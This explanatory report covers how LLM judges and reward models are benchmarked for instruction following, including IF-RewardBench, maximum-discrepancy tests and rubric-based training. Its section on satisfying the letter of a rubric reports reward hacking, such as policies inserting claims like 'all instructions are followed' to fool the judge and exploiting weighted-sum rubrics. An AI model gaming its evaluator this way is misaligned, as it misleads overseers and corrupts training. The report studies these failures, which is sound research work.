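Models that are better at solving problems also tend to be better at judging answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) compared how often models solved problems with how often they judged other answers correctly. The correlations were 0.80 in mathematics, 0.71 on a test of general knowledge and 0.90 in programming. There are exceptions among strong models. *UQ* (2025), a benchmark of unsolved questions, reports that models that answer better don't always check answers better, and that o3 checks answers better than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

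Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, studied open-ended instructions. They ranked 15 models by how often GPT-4o preferred their answers to a baseline model's, then ranked the same models by how often they agreed with GPT-4o's choices between answers. The rank correlation between the two was 0.97 on Arena-Hard's prompts, which are mostly technical, and 0.84 on AlpacaEval's, which are more open-ended.

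The correlation was 0.97 only after the team dropped about half the comparisons because GPT-4o changed its choice when the answers swapped places. Without this filter, it was 0.79. Both rankings also used GPT-4o's judgments as the standard, so a model with similar preferences would do well on each.

The same paper lists IFEval scores, which measure obedience in particular, beside judging scores for 23 models. The rank correlation between the two works out to 0.82. Among the 15 models that scored at least 80% on IFEval, it is only about 0.51, so judging scores are a poor way to choose between models that already follow simple constraints well.

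Two of the weaker models show how much a model's ability to follow instructions can differ from its ability to judge answers. Llama 3 8B scored 77.1% on IFEval, but its agreement with GPT-4o's choices was only 6.4 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Qwen 1.5 72B scored 61.8% on IFEval and 51.6 as a judge. The judging score reflects GPT-4o's general preferences, so it doesn't isolate the ability to spot a broken instruction. Liu, Liu and Cohan also warn that a developer could raise a model's judging score by training it specifically to judge, without improving what it writes.

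Correlations across models also don't show whether a model obeys the same instructions that it judges correctly. Suppose a model judges 80% of instructions correctly and obeys 80% when it writes. If it fails at both tasks on the same instructions, it obeys every instruction that it judges correctly. If the two kinds of failure are independent, it breaks one in five of the instructions that it judges correctly.

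*Do Before You Judge* (2025) therefore compares the two abilities question by question. It also controls for whether the answer being judged is correct, since a lenient judge will seem accurate when most of the answers are right. A developer could make a similar comparison with the library task by having a model summarise 150 council reports and then judge pairs of summaries of the same reports.

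## What do single pairs leave untested, and what tests have followed them?

A single pair tests whether an evaluator can pick the better of two answers to one request, but not whether it can rank several answers, keep track of a long conversation or identify the requirement that an answer broke. Newer tests cover these abilities with more answers per instruction and a checklist of the instruction's requirements. Another approach replaces the fixed test set with cases on which reward models disagree.

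### What a fixed set of pairs misses

LLMBar's instructions come without any earlier conversation. In everyday use, someone might ask for two-sentence summaries in their first message and expect the limit to apply to the fifth report they paste in. The model may also have a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the developer that take priority over the user's requests. Wen and colleagues, who built IF-RewardBench, found that none of the five earlier tests of evaluators they compared, including LLMBar, covers conversations or system prompts.

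The pairs also test a narrow range of requirements. Most of LLMBar's wrong answers respond to a different request, while RewardBench 2's Precise Instruction Following section uses only rules that a program can check, one per prompt. Real instructions often combine rules or make one depend on another. Wen and colleagues give the example of a request to describe a painting in English if it shows an animal and in Chinese otherwise.

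A gold label records only which of two answers is better, but training often depends on how a judge scores a whole group of answers. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, the model being trained writes several answers to a prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If the judge always finds the best answer but puts the others in the wrong order, training will reinforce some bad answers and discourage some good ones.

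Public test sets can also end up in training data. LLMBar has been online since 2023, so a newer judge may have been trained on its pairs and labels. A judge that would otherwise get 75% of the pairs right would score 80% if it had memorised the labels of a fifth of the set. RewardBench 2 used previously unpublished prompts, but these also became available when the team released the benchmark.

LLMBar's filter also favoured pairs that ChatGPT got wrong in 2023, so the set may contain few examples of mistakes that today's judges make.

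### When the scores stop separating judges

In March 2026, Wen and colleagues reported that LLMBar and RewardBench 2 were approaching saturation. On LLMBar's Adversarial pairs, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.6, GPT-5 mini and the 8-billion-parameter reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored between 85.3% and 88.7%. The best judged only about 11 more pairs correctly than the worst.

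The case for RewardBench 2 is weaker. The same five evaluators scored between 51.3% and 79.4% on its Precise Instruction Following section, which separates them well. Those scores are for picking the one right answer from four, whereas Wen and colleagues based their remark on single pairs, where a score of 79.4% would correspond to about 92%.

Later results for the benchmarks as a whole are higher. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model scored 97.6% on the first RewardBench and 87.6% on RewardBench 2. Its score on RewardBench 2 was 95.0% when that benchmark was split into pairs. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 95.6% of RewardBench's labels. On JudgeBench, the test of factual and logical errors, it matched 96.4% of the labels when ties were ignored, compared with 83.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

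Saturated pairs can still identify a poor judge. In Wen and colleagues' test, Llama 3.1 8B got only 43.9% of LLMBar's Adversarial pairs right, so these pairs are still worth running for a developer who plans to use a small judge.

### Ranking several answers with a checklist

IF-RewardBench has 842 instructions and 6,011 answers. The instructions include 393 single requests, 202 that come at the end of a conversation and 247 that involve a system prompt. Wen and colleagues took some from public benchmarks and real chatbot use, and had a language model write others by adding requirements to simple requests. Each instruction has a checklist of requirements, 5.4 on average. A language model drafted most of the checklists, and people corrected them.

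For each instruction, a single language model wrote all eight answers, which keeps their style similar. The team used 16 models to write answers across the benchmark. Two people marked whether each answer met each requirement, except where a program could check it, and an inspector resolved disagreements.

The team recorded a preference between two answers only if one was at least as good on every requirement and better on at least one. Let $j_{vk}$ be 1 if answer $v$ meets requirement $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. Answer $v$ is better than answer $u$ when

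$$j_{vk} \ge j_{uk} \ \text{for every } k \qquad \text{and} \qquad j_{vk} > j_{uk} \ \text{for at least one } k.$$

Suppose the library request has three requirements: write two sentences, give no opinion and report the vote. Summary A meets all three, which gives (1,1,1). Summary B leaves out the vote, which gives (1,1,0), and summary C adds an opinion, which gives (1,0,1). A is better than both B and C, but B and C are not comparable because each meets a requirement that the other breaks.

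Now suppose a judge ranks B first, A second and C third. It is right that A beats C and wrong that B beats A. For a ranking without ties, Kendall's rank correlation is the number of correct preferences $n_+$ minus the number of wrong ones $n_-$, divided by their total:

$$\tau = \frac{n_+ - n_-}{n_+ + n_-} = \frac{1-1}{2} = 0.$$

A perfect ranking scores 1 and a completely reversed one scores −1. The share of preferences that the judge gets right is $(1+\tau)/2$, so a correlation of 0.6 corresponds to about 80%. The benchmark uses a version of the measure that allows for ties.

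Two people then checked every preference, and the team kept the 71% that both considered correct and clear. They removed pairs in which the answers differed greatly in style or the worse answer was better written. In the remaining pairs, the better answer is the longer one 49% of the time, so preferring longer answers doesn't help a judge. But this filtering also removes the surface appeal of the worse answer, which is what makes a pair adversarial. A judge could score well on IF-RewardBench and still choose the warm five-sentence summary over the plain one, so the benchmark can't replace a test like LLMBar.

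### How well can evaluators rank the answers?

Wen and colleagues tested language-model judges with and without a checklist. With one, the judge marked each requirement separately, and the answer's score was the share it marked as met. Without one, the judge compared whole answers two at a time. Reward models can't use a checklist this way, so they only scored whole answers.

| Evaluator | LLMBar Adversarial, % | IF-RewardBench, with checklist | IF-RewardBench, whole answers |
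|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | – | 0.755 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 0.609 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.7 | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5 mini | 85.3 | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| GLM-4.6 | 86.8 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.1 | 0.395 | 0.288 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 88.1 | – | 0.133 |

All eight dedicated reward models averaged below 0.2 on whole answers. The best of them, the Skywork model in the table, got roughly 57% of preferences right, although it had matched DeepSeek-V3.2 on LLMBar. Human annotators who had not worked on the data scored 0.755, which suggests that some of the labels are open to dispute.

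Judges had the most trouble noticing broken requirements. The team measured this with an F1 score, which is high only if a judge finds most violations and raises few false alarms. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.681 on violations and 0.909 on requirements that answers met, while GLM-4.6 scored 0.531 and 0.880. The scores on met requirements are high partly because answers met about three-quarters of all requirements. A judge that approved everything would score about 0.85 on requirements met and zero on violations.

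Judges did better on rules about numbers and format than on rules about style or playing a role. Conditional requirements, such as the one about the painting, were harder than requirements that all applied together. Judges also did worse when there were more requirements or the conversation was longer. Answers from stronger models were harder to rank, probably because they were better and more alike. Evaluators are therefore likely to find ranking answers harder as the models writing them improve.

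The worst results came from 50 instructions in which the system prompt often conflicted with the user's request. In one, the system prompt requires a single sentence in double quotation marks, and the user asks for at least two sentences in single quotation marks about a holiday in Algiers. The gold label marks the answer that obeys the system prompt as better, but GPT-5 mini and GLM-4.6 both chose the other answer. GLM-4.6 had a correlation of −0.57 across the 50 instructions, which means that it systematically preferred answers that followed the user's request. This is a serious fault in a judge for a company's customer-service model, but stating in the judge's prompt which instructions take priority could prevent much of it.

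Wen and colleagues also tested whether their benchmark, IF-RewardBench, predicts how well an evaluator does at best-of-8 selection. Language models wrote eight answers to each of 300 new instructions from a chat platform, people marked the answers against checklists, and 15 evaluators chose among them. Calculated from the published scores, the rank correlation between an evaluator's whole-answer score on IF-RewardBench and the quality of its choices is 0.95. The correlation is 0.81 for LLMBar's Adversarial pairs and 0.80 for RewardBench 2's Precise Instruction Following section.

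The differences were small, though. The best evaluator's choices met 85.7% of the requirements and the worst's met 79.6%. IF-RewardBench also had an advantage as a predictor, because the same team used the same labelling method for both sets of answers. The team did not train any policies, so the experiment can't show whether a better score on the benchmark leads to better results from RLHF.

### Results from later in 2026

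In June 2026 *Skill-RM* reported a correlation of 0.524 on whole answers, slightly above Gemini 3 Flash's 0.513. Its judge is the open model Qwen3.5-27B, which scored 0.411 as an ordinary judge. The improvement came from giving the judge a written procedure and a collection of checklists, scoring rules and small programs that it could open when needed. On other benchmarks, pasting such material straight into the prompt made the same judge worse. On instructions with system prompts, Skill-RM scored 0.413, below Gemini 3 Flash's 0.489.

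Newer judges still miss broken requirements. *MCJudgeBench* (2026) labels whether an answer meets, partly meets or breaks each requirement. Gemini 3.1 Pro with thinking scored 0.858 on the benchmark's measure of accuracy, only slightly higher than the older and smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without thinking, which scored 0.855. Most answers meet most requirements, so accuracy is a poor measure of whether a judge detects violations. On an average that weights the three labels equally, the models scored 0.598 and 0.518, respectively.

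### Searching for disagreement

A researcher can also build a test by finding pairs on which existing reward models disagree. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) developed a way to do this in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*. They sampled 1,000 prompts from a pool of rewritten benchmark questions and collected five answers to each from a pool of 20 language models. Ten reward models scored the answers, and the team rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1. The discrepancy between reward models $A$ and $B$ over answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ is

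$$\big|\,[s_A(y_1)-s_A(y_2)]-[s_B(y_1)-s_B(y_2)]\,\big|,$$

where $s$ is the rescaled score. Suppose $A$ gives the plain library summary 0.9 and the warm one 0.3, while $B$ gives them 0.4 and 0.7. The discrepancy is $|0.6-(-0.3)| = 0.9$.

For each of the 45 pairings of reward models, the team kept the ten cases with the largest discrepancy between the two models. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the better answer in each of these 450 cases. Labelling every pair of answers would have taken 10,000 judgments. A reward model won a case if it agreed with Claude and the other model did not, and the Bradley–Terry formula turned the wins into a ranking. Anyone can draw new cases when new reward models appear, so memorising old cases is of little use.

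The resulting ranking was very different from RewardBench 2's. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the strongest models on that benchmark, came last, agreeing with Claude in 24.9% of its cases. An older Skywork model with 27 billion parameters came first with 91.6%. The method searches for cases where one reward model's success is likely to be the other's failure, so these figures are not ordinary accuracies.

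The new order doesn't necessarily mean RewardBench 2 was wrong. Claude's prompt covered general qualities such as accuracy, clarity and depth, but did not tell it to check each requirement. In one published case, the question is what happens if a single lemming jumps off a cliff. Both answers explain that lemmings' mass suicide is a myth. A Skywork reward model scored the shorter one higher, while Claude chose the one that opens by calling the question fantastic. Three researchers, voting on 200 cases, agreed with Claude 94.5% of the time, so its choices are close to those of human readers, who can also fall for surface appeal.

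The rescaling may also affect the ranking. If a reward model gives one extreme score, rescaling squeezes its other scores together. The largest discrepancies will then tend to be cases where the other model is most confident, and it is probably right more often than usual in those cases.

The method also misses errors that reward models share. If all ten preferred the warm summary by similar margins, the discrepancy would be small and the pair would probably never enter the test. The selected cases also did not help much as training data for instruction following. After Luo and colleagues trained a reward model on 4,500 of them, its overall score on RewardBench 2 rose from 56.8% to 59.9%. Its score on Precise Instruction Following rose by only 1.5 points, and its score on Focus, the section on answers to the wrong question, fell by 5.4.

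### Expert-written rubrics as a test

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging answers to a particular prompt. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses rubrics to test the model that writes the answers directly. Its benchmark has 1,645 prompts, made up of 402 complex single requests, 736 conversations and 507 cases with system prompts. Experts wrote every prompt and a rubric of up to 20 criteria for each, and kept only the prompts on which a language model's final answer had failed.

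The data company Surge AI supplied the experts, so it has a commercial interest in promoting this approach. Surge AI (2025) describes a conversation in which a user plans a weekend in Florida. By the fourth message, the user has moved dinner from 6:00 to 6:15 and wants to be back at a hotel 40 minutes away by 8:00. The plan must therefore have them leave by 7:20, a time the user never mentions. A rubric can include that criterion, but a general-purpose program that checks word counts or keywords can't test for it. Rubrics can also apply a rule to one part of an answer, whereas IFEval and IFBench check every rule against the whole answer, as *LIFT* (2026) notes.

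OpenAI's o3-mini checks each criterion, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them. GPT-5's answers passed 77.9% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro's 74.7% and Claude 4 Sonnet's 63.8%. These models date from 2025. The scores depend heavily on the judge. If a judge wrongly rejected 3% of the criteria that answers met, a flawless answer to a prompt with eight criteria would pass only 78% of the time. o3-mini's F1 score was 0.723 on a separate set of answers that experts had marked.

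Such errors matter less for comparing models than for training them, because they can average out in a ranking. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a newer benchmark with several requirements and several turns, three judges graded the same answers from 14 models and ranked the models almost identically, with correlations above 0.97. On individual requirements, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 gave the same verdict 94.5% of the time, but chance would produce about 85% agreement because most answers pass. They achieved only 64% of the possible agreement beyond chance.

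### The same rubrics as a training signal

He et al. also used rubrics to train Llama 4 Maverick. They first trained a language model on experts' rubrics so that it could write rubrics for new prompts. They then trained a judge on experts' verdicts, which raised its F1 score from 0.515 to 0.728. Finally, they trained Maverick, giving it a reward of 1 if the judge found that an answer met every criterion and 0 otherwise.

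The policy's AdvancedIF score rose from 51.4% to 58.1%. Some of that gain may have come from Surge AI supplying both the training and the test prompts. On MultiChallenge, a conversation benchmark from another team, the score rose less, from 37.4% to 40.3%. By contrast, Yoon and colleagues found that rewarding a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model only for constraints a program could check lowered its score on AdvancedIF's single requests from 18.1% to 12.4%. The models and training data differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that rubrics cover more of an instruction than program-checkable constraints do.

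Rubric training takes a lot of computation because a judge has to check every criterion for every answer. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reduced this by training a simple classifier to predict GPT-4o's verdicts from the internal state of a small judge, Qwen3-1.7B, without changing the model itself. On science questions, the classifier scored 0.835 on an F1 measure that gives both verdicts equal weight. The same model scored 0.443 when it wrote its verdicts, so its internal state contained useful information that was missing from its written verdicts. When used to reward a policy, the classifier raised the policy's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643. An 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote its verdicts raised it to 0.594 and took more than ten times as long.

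### Satisfying the letter of a rubric

A higher rubric score doesn't always mean better answers. Early in He and colleagues' experiments, the policy learned to add claims such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge into passing its answers. The team added two criteria to every rubric, one against odd additions such as self-praise and one against answers that break off mid-sentence. They report that this solved the problem in their experiments, though they give examples rather than a measured rate.

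Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of failure in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o mini or the more accurate gpt-oss-120b as the judge. Three frontier models then checked the same answers against the same rubrics. Early in medical training with GPT-4o mini, all three rejected 39% of the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit. By the end, they rejected 65%. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

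Both judges often gave full credit to answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, or that discussed the right topic without making the required point. For example, a summary could pass if it mentioned the council vote but didn't give the result.

A better judge can't make up for a requirement that the rubric leaves out. Even when a model was trained with the stronger judge, frontier models using the rubric preferred its answers, while frontier models without the rubric preferred the original model's. Many of the criteria rewarded an answer for including something, and the trained model's answers became more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A preference for length can therefore return even when every criterion is reasonable on its own.

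How a rubric combines its criteria can create another loophole. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains that when the reward is a weighted sum, a policy can break an important criterion and recover the lost reward on easier ones. Suppose a library rubric has six equally weighted criteria. A summary that breaks only the "no opinion" criterion scores 0.83, while a neutral one that misses two minor details scores 0.67, so training favours the summary with an opinion.

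The all-or-nothing reward used by He and colleagues closes this loophole. It led to an average AdvancedIF score of 58.1%, compared with 53.6% when the reward was the share of criteria met. However, an answer that misses one criterion gets no more reward than an answer that misses them all. If none of the policy's answers to a difficult prompt meets every criterion, they all get the same reward and the policy learns nothing from them.

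Researchers are also trying to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the policy can't keep optimising for the same list. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training starts. Either way, developers need to compare the trained model's answers with the original model's without the rubric, because a test based on it will miss whatever it omits.
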